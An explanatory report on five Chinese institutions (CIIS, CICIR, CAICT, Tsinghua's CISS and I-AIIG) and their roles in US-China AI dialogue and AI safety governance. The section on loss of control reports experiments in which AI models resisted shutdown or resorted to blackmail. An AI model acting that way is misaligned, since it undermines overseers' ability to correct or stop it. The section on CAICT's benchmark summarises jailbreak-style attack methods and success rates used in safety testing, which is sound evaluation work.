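# CIIS and other Chinese institutions in international AI governance: CICIR, CAICT, Tsinghua CISS and I-AIIG

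## Who makes China's AI policy, and where the five institutions sit

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is the think tank of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA). Its researchers write about the international governance of artificial intelligence and discuss it with Western experts, as do researchers at four other Chinese institutions: the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and two centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

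None of the five can issue a regulation or sign an agreement with another government. The value of talking with their staff depends a good deal on who hears about the conversation afterwards, and each institution's parent body is the first clue to who that might be.

| Institution | Parent body | Founded | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIIS | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 1956 | Research and advice on diplomacy |
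| CICIR | Ministry of State Security (ties, not openly advertised) | 1965 | Analysis of foreign policy and security |
| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | 1957 | Technical research, AI model testing, drafting of standards |
| CISS | Tsinghua University | 2018 | Research and dialogue on international security |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua University | 2020 | Research and advice on AI governance |

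The parent institution is a weaker clue for the two Tsinghua centres. A university has no government portfolio, so their access depends more on their staff and whom those staff know.

### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials, usually in a personal capacity, with non-government experts. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials and industry experts. The dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is Track 2.

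Only Track 1, meaning official talks between governments, can commit a state. Scholars can design a hotline for AI accidents, but each government has to agree to answer it. Official talks also give people at lower levels permission to speak. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, stressed the need for "buy-in from Beijing" and approval from the top in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). That authority makes Track 1 talks less flexible, since officials mostly deliver positions that their governments have already cleared.

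In Track 1.5 talks, an official can hear an idea and react to it without the reaction becoming government policy. Track 2 talks let people work on questions where their governments have no position yet, and they can continue when the governments have stopped talking. But Track 2 participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone in power read the notes. For Chinese institutions, the line between official and unofficial is also less clear than the labels suggest. A CIIS scholar at a Track 2 meeting is formally an unofficial expert, but CIIS belongs to the foreign ministry.

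### Who holds power over AI

Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's China AI work, mapped the Chinese bureaucracy in detail after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he warns that outsiders understand the turf wars poorly and that parts of the map are informed speculation. The division of formal roles is clearer.

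The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Developers must register their models and put them through tests before deployment. For most of the past five years, those tests were mainly about political content. In about the last two years, by Sheehan's account, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the behaviour of AI agents. In 2025 two of those bodies, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, published a risk framework that gives considerable space to extreme risks such as loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260 is now turning the framework into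 technical standards.

The CAC is also close to the top leadership, since it serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. However, Sheehan is not aware of the CAC having extensive experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of aligning AI policy across ministries. They never announced this, and it is unclear how the coordination works. But the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023, and it leads the government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Sheehan also heard that the NDRC oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that China presents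 abroad as its counterpart to an AI safety institute. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic relations with Washington, was in the NDRC's leadership from 2014 to 2022, and a protégé of his now runs it.

MIIT oversees industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through subordinate bodies such as CAICT. The Ministry of Science and Technology had more influence on AI policy a few years ago, when it carried out the 2017 national AI plan. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission, and it now influences AI rules mostly indirectly, by advising the leadership and funding research. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service to which CICIR has ties, also has a role, though Sheehan mentions it only briefly, as a participant in testing for cyber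 vulnerabilities.

The MFA leads on AI diplomacy. Sheehan does not attribute to it any role in testing models or drafting the domestic rules. The ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates AI affairs, and its head has the title Coordinator for AI Affairs. Sun Xiaobo briefed reporters under that title in Shanghai before the World AI Conference, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

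The arrangement assigns AI to diplomats who usually work on disarmament and strategic stability. Sheehan would rather see them lead a Chinese delegation than the regional specialists who led the 2024 delegation. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an arms control approach may prove unworkable for talks on testing and releasing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because so much commercial interest is at stake. These views are compatible, since arms control diplomats may be the MFA's best-prepared people and still be poorly suited to talks on model evaluation, which need the CAC or MIIT to take part.

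Sheehan finds that, throughout the system, the people best placed to engage with Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to engage. The Asia Society analysts find a similar "expertise-authority gap" in both Beijing and Washington. Neither work argues that this gap accounts for much of think tanks' usefulness, but it is a reasonable inference, since think tanks employ people who can talk to foreigners and then write to decision-makers. CIIS writes to a ministry whose claim to authority is much stronger on diplomacy than on the technology.

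### The official line

China's public position has changed little since October 2023, when Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* summarises it as saying that the United Nations should play the central role and that rules should rest on broad consensus, not on the preferences of a small group of countries. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November, a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's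 *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). China's position gained an institution in July 2026, when governments signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. There were reportedly 29 signatories, though the foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) gives no count. Xi's speech there was largely an offer to developing countries, with 5,000 training places over five years and application centres to be set up with regional groupings such as the African Union. On safety, Xi wanted AI "always under human control". In the same passage he opposed stretching the concept of national security too far, most likely a complaint about American technology controls.

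### Official talks with the United States

Bilateral talks with Washington are in some tension with China's position on the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether the talks marked a shift in China's stance, Guo restated the UN position and added that China was also willing to use the intergovernmental channel. China has pursued both the UN and bilateral tracks, with different people in charge of each.

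China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. Sheehan, following the order of the Chinese readout, lists the other participants as the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. National Security Council and State Department officials led the American side. The choice of a regional department suggests that Beijing treated AI as one item in managing relations with Washington, and Geopolitechs compares it to the earlier climate talks. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector. The meeting produced no joint statement and no project.

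Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The channel then lapsed, which the Asia Society analysts attribute mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats ran it and no institution with technical capacity and authority had an interest in continuing it. They may be right, but the change of US president is a simpler explanation. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as unenthusiastic about AI safety talks and far more concerned with chips and export controls.

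Talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House did not formally announce it then. Trump told Fox News that it was hard for competitors to agree on guardrails, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

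Bessent's involvement shifted discussion of AI towards the trade negotiators. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Bessent and He Lifeng opened talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September, with AI on the agenda alongside tariffs and critical minerals. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) can be misread, because this was the first AI session only within the trade talks, and the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years before.

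Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another's intentions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had yet explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also use different names for the subject, and the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term.

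People involved on the Chinese side seem to have regarded September as a rushed beginning. One told Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account that published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been very short and that the specifics would wait for November. The commentary set out a possible agenda that began with a shared grading of AI risks, including what counts as serious loss of control, and then moved to the scope, deadlines and content of incident reports. Bessent's plans overlapped with this agenda. Before leaving for China, he said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

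Whether that round took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for November. Officials may have held a working session without announcing it, folded it into the summit, or postponed it. Public records do not show which, or who was to lead either side in a November round.

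After returning home, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments stand by it, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But the Chinese account includes only Xi's general phrase about human control and does not mention military operations, and neither side has explained how such a rule would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

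Foreign Minister Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, who oversees the CAC, were all present in Shenzhen, though their attendance is only suggestive of who leads on AI. The MFA led in Geneva. In 2026 its spokespeople have announced and defended the talks, but the most visible Chinese negotiator has been He Lifeng, whose ties are to the NDRC and the trade team. CIIS therefore advises a ministry that speaks for China on AI at the United Nations but may no longer lead on it with Washington. The two presidents can next discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

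## CIIS and CICIR: the think tanks of the foreign and state security ministries

The MFA administers CIIS directly, and former ambassadors lead it. In *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study for the Berlin institute MERICS, Grünberg and Stec (2024) count around 200 employees in eight departments, which partly match the ministry's regional desks. The departments they name cover regions, strategy and the world economy, and none is for technology. In 2020 CIIS became one of China's 29 "national high-level think tanks", a status that links it to the Party's publicity department and gives its papers a route to the top leadership. That year CIIS and the ministry also opened a research centre on Xi Jinping's thought on diplomacy.

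Most of CIIS's advice stays within the party and government. Chinese leaders respond to think tank papers with written comments called *pishi*, in which they can approve an idea, ask for changes or commission a new study. Think tanks compete for these comments, which serve as a measure of influence, but outsiders rarely see them. Leaders also ask think tanks for background before meeting foreigners.

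The more public part of CIIS's work is explaining policy. Its bimonthly journal, *China International Studies*, publishes articles by senior officials setting out their ideas, and Wang Yi contributed to half of the 2022 issues. The centre on Xi's thought helps turn his ideological positions into a foreign policy agenda. CIIS staff also defend policy in the foreign press. In August 2022, Xu Bu of CIIS told readers of the Khmer Times that the United States should stop interfering over Taiwan.

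Even so, Grünberg and Stec class CIIS as an adviser and reserve the label "unofficial diplomats" for organizations such as the Center for China and Globalization, which exist mainly to talk to foreigners. CIIS's English web pages are years behind the Chinese ones. One would therefore expect to find little from CIIS on AI in English, whether or not its researchers work on the subject inside the ministry.

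### What CIIS has published on AI

The clearest statement by a CIIS researcher is *China-U.S. AI Dialogue More Relevant than Ever* (Yuan 2024). Yuan Sha, who works in CIIS's department for American studies, wrote it in August 2024, during the American election campaign. The article opens with fakes from the campaign, including robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Yuan argues that both governments have a reason to compare practices and build confidence, because Americans fear that AI will disrupt their elections and China fears that "malign actors" will use it to stir up social unrest. Yuan mentions AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction only briefly, before turning to "weapons of mass distraction", meaning deepfakes and disinformation.

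Yuan blames three things for putting the talks at risk: American politicians accusing China of election interference, export controls on advanced chips, and Sam Altman of OpenAI presenting AI competition as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism.

Nearly all of this fits the official line. *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) collects the text of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and five Chinese essays on it. The initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, as well as technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Yuan applies these positions to relations between China and the United States, but with a different emphasis. Yuan treats cooperation between the two countries as essential to global governance, while the ministry's spokespeople put the UN first. Yuan reconciles the two by pointing out that each country had supported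 the other's AI resolution in the General Assembly.

CIIS's journal also published *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025), a 30-page overview of the field and China's approach to it, in its fourth issue of 2025. Cai Cuihong works outside CIIS, as a professor at a Fudan University institute in Shanghai that is a policy research partner of the MFA. The ministry can evidently get AI expertise from universities, so it has less need for CIIS to build its own.

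Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published Cai's view of talks with Washington in a May 2026 newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She wants both sides to share incident reports and methods for testing models, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. She thinks the agenda should stay with high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI or open-source models. She also wants developing countries to have a say. Her agenda is much more specific than Yuan's, but it is her own rather than CIIS's.

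There is even less evidence of CIIS meetings on AI. One search in Chinese for CIIS seminars on AI governance in 2026, and one in English for CIIS dialogues on the subject, turned up no meeting with Western partners. Two searches are far too few to show that there were none. Neither search was for articles by CIIS staff, so the institute may have published something more recent than Yuan's piece. CIIS does meet Westerners, and its researchers have resumed visits to Brussels since the pandemic. Grünberg and Stec note that such exchanges seldom produce public readouts, so AI could easily have come up without any public record.

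### The CPIFA dialogue

Another body, the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), runs the best-documented unofficial AI channel close to the foreign ministry. Despite its name, CPIFA mainly hosts foreign politicians and former officials. Its rank and its people tie it to the ministry. Grünberg and Stec describe it as "a vice-ministerial organ for foreign relations". Its president, Wang Chao, is a former vice foreign minister, and one of its advisers, Cui Tiankai, was ambassador to Washington.

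CPIFA runs a Track 2 dialogue on AI with a group of Americans led by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. The second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA's notice (2024). The third, also by video, took place on 28 February 2025, after the official channel had lapsed and a new US administration had taken office.

CPIFA's notice of the third meeting (2025) names much of the Chinese delegation. Besides Cui, the delegation included Xue Lan, who leads I-AIIG at Tsinghua; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; a senior vice president of Baidu; and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council. The topic was current risks in AI governance and "proposed recommendations". CPIFA published no recommendations afterwards and reported only that both sides wanted to keep talking. Later rounds may have taken place.

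CPIFA seems to fill a role that one might have expected CIIS to play. A dialogue with Summers and Mundie needs a host with rank and good contacts, and the host can bring in technical experts from elsewhere. CPIFA brought them in from Tsinghua, the Academy and industry, and its incomplete list of delegates includes nobody from CIIS. The MFA also has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke alongside the UN's deputy secretary-general at a conference on AI and human development in Xi'an in August 2026, according to the ministry. With Sun for official business and CPIFA for prominent Americans, the ministry has little need for CIIS to convene meetings on AI. This is an inference from who attends which events, and evidence of private CIIS meetings could overturn it.

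### CICIR and its ministry

CICIR's tie to the Ministry of State Security is well documented, though Chinese sources rarely mention it. Much of the public evidence comes from *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, an American intelligence office that analysed foreign media. Its best evidence is from *Liaowang*, a magazine of China's official Xinhua news agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry in 2009. Geng Huichang, who became minister of state security in 2007, had been CICIR's president in the early 1990s. The profile also draws on the political scientist David Shambaugh, who wrote in 2002 that the ministry provided most of CICIR's funding and that CICIR's "principal customer" was the Party's top foreign policy group.

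Other claims in the profile deserve less weight. Two Hong Kong magazines disagreed over whether CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau", and one of them had a reputation for sensationalism. The profile is also 15 years old, but "affiliated with the ministry" is still the standard description of CICIR. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that publishes translations of CICIR's work, described it that way in 2026.

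CICIR had 380 staff in 2011, considerably more than CIIS has now, and one of its institutes already studied information security. Today its Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies, led by Li Yan, covers AI. CIIS has no obvious equivalent to this institute.

In May 2020 the press obtained an internal report in which CICIR warned that hostility to China after the coronavirus outbreak could push relations with the United States into confrontation (Lee, 2020, *China's think tanks*). This is only one report, but it shows CICIR giving its superiors unwelcome news.

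### What CICIR's researchers have written on AI

Li Yan's May 2024 essay in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* is a commentary that mostly praises Xi's initiative. Its most substantive part is about risk. Li argues that if nobody can predict where a technology is going, it is by definition high-risk and more complicated to govern. Li therefore recommends that regulators break the risk down into what can go wrong in the technology, its applications, the rules and society at large. Li also wants standards, technical evaluations, and agencies that stay flexible and learn from feedback. Internationally, Li worries most about a widening gap between rich and poor countries, and argues that AI should not be a winner-takes-all game.

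*America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), an essay from December 2025, responds to President Trump's order to combine federal data, laboratory computing and automated experiments for AI-driven science. The administration had likened the project to the Manhattan Project, a comparison Li rejects. Li argues that the bomb was a single engineering goal that a government could reach by concentrating resources in secret, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power, and the knowledge spreads. As evidence, Li cites the progress of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open models, despite restrictions on chips. The essay also lists practical obstacles for the United States, including cuts to research funding and a strained power grid.

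Li's analysis of a rival's industrial policy is competent but has little to do with governance. Li describes AI competition as a "protracted war" and proposes nothing for the two governments to discuss. The claim about chips also needs care, because China's progress under export controls shows that the controls did not stop it but is little evidence of how much they slowed it.

CICIR's fullest case for cooperation came from its Institute of American Studies, where a research group published *The Great Changes in the World* on 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. The group describes the China-US relationship as a "strategic stalemate" and looks for a framework of "constructive" strategic stability that would let the two countries coexist while the old international order breaks down. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun defended the new AI dialogue in almost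 the same words, as part of a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times. CICIR may have helped to shape the phrase, or its researchers may have adopted wording that officials had already chosen.

On AI, the group draws on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, and cites Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the group's argument that loss of control over AI could set off crises in several domains, including nuclear, biological and financial security, and that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework. The second claim goes further than Yuan did and is in tension with Beijing's objections to small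 groups of powerful countries writing the rules.

Three weeks later, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li 2026), by another CICIR author, argued instead that the danger lay in who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had limited the model to selected users, including the American and British governments, and Li called this an "exclusive AI club" that made technological independence a matter of national security for China. (The byline is Li Yan, director of CICIR's President's Office, who may or may not be the same person as the head of the technology institute.) The research group published its conciliatory essay in Chinese, while Li's combative one appeared in English on the website China-US Focus, so Chinese think tanks do not always reserve their softer language for foreign readers.

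### The cyber dialogues

CICIR has a long record of talks with Western experts on cybersecurity, the closest precedent for talks on AI. It started a dialogue with CSIS in 2010. At a May 2011 meeting at CICIR's headquarters, the Americans brought officials from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese participants came from the MFA, the People's Liberation Army, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to CSIS (2011). The talks covered restraint in the use of cyberattacks and better communication in a crisis, but *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reported no agreement on limiting espionage.

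At the tenth round, in January 2017, Sulmeyer and Chang met people from the foreign and defence ministries, the CAC and CNCERT, as well as from the security services "via think tank links" (*Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace*, 2017). The CAC and CNCERT now work on AI rules and risks. As far as Sheehan knows, the CAC has little experience in talking with foreign officials, but CICIR had at least brought some CAC officials together with Americans.

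The conversation was not always productive. Sulmeyer and Chang's counterparts insisted that nobody could reliably trace a cyberattack to its source, or that only the United States could. Some were openly pleased that Russia had apparently interfered in an American election. At another round that November, Chinese participants had several proposals for reviving UN talks on state behaviour online but would not discuss military cyber operations. When the Americans asked about articles in Chinese military journals, the Chinese participants told them to stick to official documents (Segal 2017, *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*). Talks on military AI could easily meet the same resistance.

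These participants' accounts run only to 2017, and the series may have continued. CICIR did keep meeting other Western experts. CICIR and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) ran a Sino-European Cyber Dialogue that brought 42 people to Beijing in September 2019 with support from the Dutch, Estonian and Swiss foreign ministries, according to HCSS's *8th Sino-European Cyber Dialogue (SECD) takes place in Beijing*. The organisers called that meeting Track 1.5, but two years later, in HCSS's *Ninth Sino-European Cyber Dialogue*, they called the series Track 2, although governments still backed it. In October 2025 CICIR held its 16th dialogue with the Japan Institute of International Affairs in Tokyo, on relations among Japan, China and the United States, according to JIIA (2025). AI was not a listed topic at any of these meetings, but CICIR researchers did attend a forum on AI and international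 security that CISS (2026) hosted at Tsinghua in January.

### The dispute over meeting CICIR

Critics object that meeting CICIR means meeting an intelligence service. The argument intensified in 2011, after Vice President Biden met five Chinese experts at the American embassy in Beijing for what his schedule listed as a discussion with academics. The Washington Times (2011), citing a CIA report, described one of the five, CICIR president Cui Liru, as a longtime state security officer working undercover.

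The objection is especially strong for AI because the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, and models that can find them are among the topics Americans most want to discuss. An American who explains to CICIR how a laboratory tests such a model, or where its safeguards are weak, may be helping the ministry's operational staff. Even if the American shares no secrets, CICIR learns what the American side is worried about.

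Defenders of these meetings reply that CICIR is worth talking to because decision-makers read its analysis. Its reach also extends beyond its own ministry. Cui, for example, joined an expert committee that advised the MFA in 2008. Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Chang knew that the security services were represented but still thought it important to keep the channel open whatever the political climate. In CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), Segal argued for continuing the same talks.

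The reply is persuasive for discussions of policy but weak for technology. A message about what Washington would regard as a dangerous AI incident is worth sending to CICIR because intelligence analysts will pass it on. Details of model testing should go through an official channel, if they are shared at all. Participants also need to know whom they are meeting, which they could not have learned from Biden's schedule. Avoiding CICIR would not solve the problem, since a CIIS researcher will also report back to a ministry, and Grünberg and Stec find that Chinese think tanks in general have to keep to official messages abroad.

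### What to discuss first

In their published work, CIIS and CICIR propose different starting points for AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Yuan would begin with deepfakes, disinformation and their effect on social order, while CICIR's American studies group focuses on loss of control and the crises it could cause.

CICIR's concern, loss of control over AI, is a better starting point for talks than disinformation, which soon leads to arguments about censorship. In January 2017 the Chinese participants told Sulmeyer and Chang that fake news in the American election showed why China was right to regulate the internet. No American administration could build on that position. Loss of control raises hard technical questions, but neither government has a political reason to want it.

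This difference probably reflects changes in the technology and the news rather than a disagreement between two ministries. Yuan was writing during an election campaign, 20 months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. In May 2024, CICIR's Li Yan was more concerned with the gap between rich and poor countries than with loss of control. By May 2026 Cai, writing in CIIS's journal, had an agenda much like CICIR's. A CIIS researcher writing about the new dialogue today might well start with loss of control too.

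## CAICT and I-AIIG: model testing, standards and policy advice

CAICT's staff test AI models, while researchers at CIIS and CICIR write about what the models might do. CAICT's staff also draft technical standards and run the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of Chinese AI companies. Yu Xiaohui is both CAICT's president and the alliance's secretary-general, so CAICT can put a question to most of the country's large AI developers at once.

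The standards turn general principles into instructions companies can follow. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a guide to safety governance for companies, gives one example. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for how developers should organise their staff, procedures and risk controls over an AI system's whole life. CAICT also keeps a database where security firms and independent hackers can report AI vulnerabilities.

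This work brings CAICT close to several parts of the government. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter of translations from Chinese, lists the affiliations of the governance report's four authors as CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, in April 2024 and built it with more than 30 partner organisations. It has over a million test items under three headings: red lines, data security and social ethics. Testers combine the items with more than 20 methods of attack, such as hiding a forbidden request inside a harmless one. The first version also had categories including "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In 2025 CAICT reorganised the framework and made frontier risks one of its five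 parts.

The most regular results concern hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. CAICT found rates above 10% in language models and above 30% in models that also handle images or sound.

CAICT's tests of coding models are more relevant to international talks, because they measure how easily someone could use a model for a cyberattack. It built more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages by turning code fragments from open-source projects into risky tasks and adding malicious instructions. In July 2025 it reported on 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

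Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with the more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted in 53.7% of cases when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These findings are frank for a state body testing its own country's leading models. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out, which makes them much less useful to anyone choosing or fixing a model. All 15 models are open, so a foreign institute could run the same tests as a modest, practical joint project if CAICT shared its test items.

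In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for another round of testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The programme covered coding models again, along with AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop large models.

The newest published result, from 5 November, concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. According to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), the 26 models gave in 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5% of the time. Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5%, and one was in between. Evidently, only some developers have learned to control this behaviour.

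CAICT based that test partly on an evaluation framework MIIT issued in 2026, which suggests that its testing and the ministry's rules are now linked. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models, with concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT would be an obvious contributor, but its involvement is unconfirmed.

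### Why CAICT ranks loss of control low

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" for governance. The summary at the top of Concordia AI's newsletter attributes the report only to a "state-affiliated think tank", but the newsletter names CAICT further down, and ChinAI translated the report under CAICT's name.

CAICT prioritizes risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. A risk with grave consequences that already appears in current systems gets high priority. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots get medium priority because they are common but do limited damage. CAICT considers losing control over a human-level AI very severe but unlikely in the near term, and rates the maturity of the technology as low. It therefore recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

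This ranks what regulators should do first and does not imply that loss of control is a minor danger. Its weakness is the low estimate of likelihood, on which the whole result depends. Regulators who wait until a risk is likely and the technology is mature may have little time to prepare. CAICT's own governance report, published two months later, cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of one scenario. The tests were artificial, but they make "low maturity" harder to defend.

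The ranking also came five months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. CICIR's American studies group wrote about loss of control after that disclosure, and CAICT may have changed its view since. CAICT's position also suits an institution under the industry ministry that works daily with companies that want to deploy AI now.

In its November report, CAICT also observes that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A good score on a Chinese benchmark may therefore reveal little about the dangers that concern a British or American institute. The report omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, because Yu had publicly warned about AI's misuse in those fields four months earlier.

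### The company commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted through the alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called this the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken.

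The commitments are non-binding, like the similar ones that international developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. An important difference is that the Seoul text puts more weight on thresholds, levels of danger at which a developer has to take additional measures, while under the Chinese text each company is to set its own "realistic" risk baselines.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and 18 companies disclosed some of what they were doing in July. CAICT's website summarised 43 practices, which Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) found too generic to give much insight into any one company. Five more companies had joined by then: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

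In the same month, CAICT presented an expanded text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai together with Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and another research body. The framework added a promise to take part in international dialogue and broadened the language on preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which it did not define. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

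DeepSeek signed in 2024, and the absence of its name in 2025 is only weak evidence that it withdrew or refused. The full 2025 text, which the security news site Secrss (2025) republished with CAICT's statement, names members of CnAISDA as the initiators and lists no company signatories. CAICT said it would work with the companies that had already signed to put the new version into practice.

Companies' published safety results are a better test, and the record is poor. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and only nine models had one by release day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). At least six of the nine developers had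 signed the 2024 commitments.

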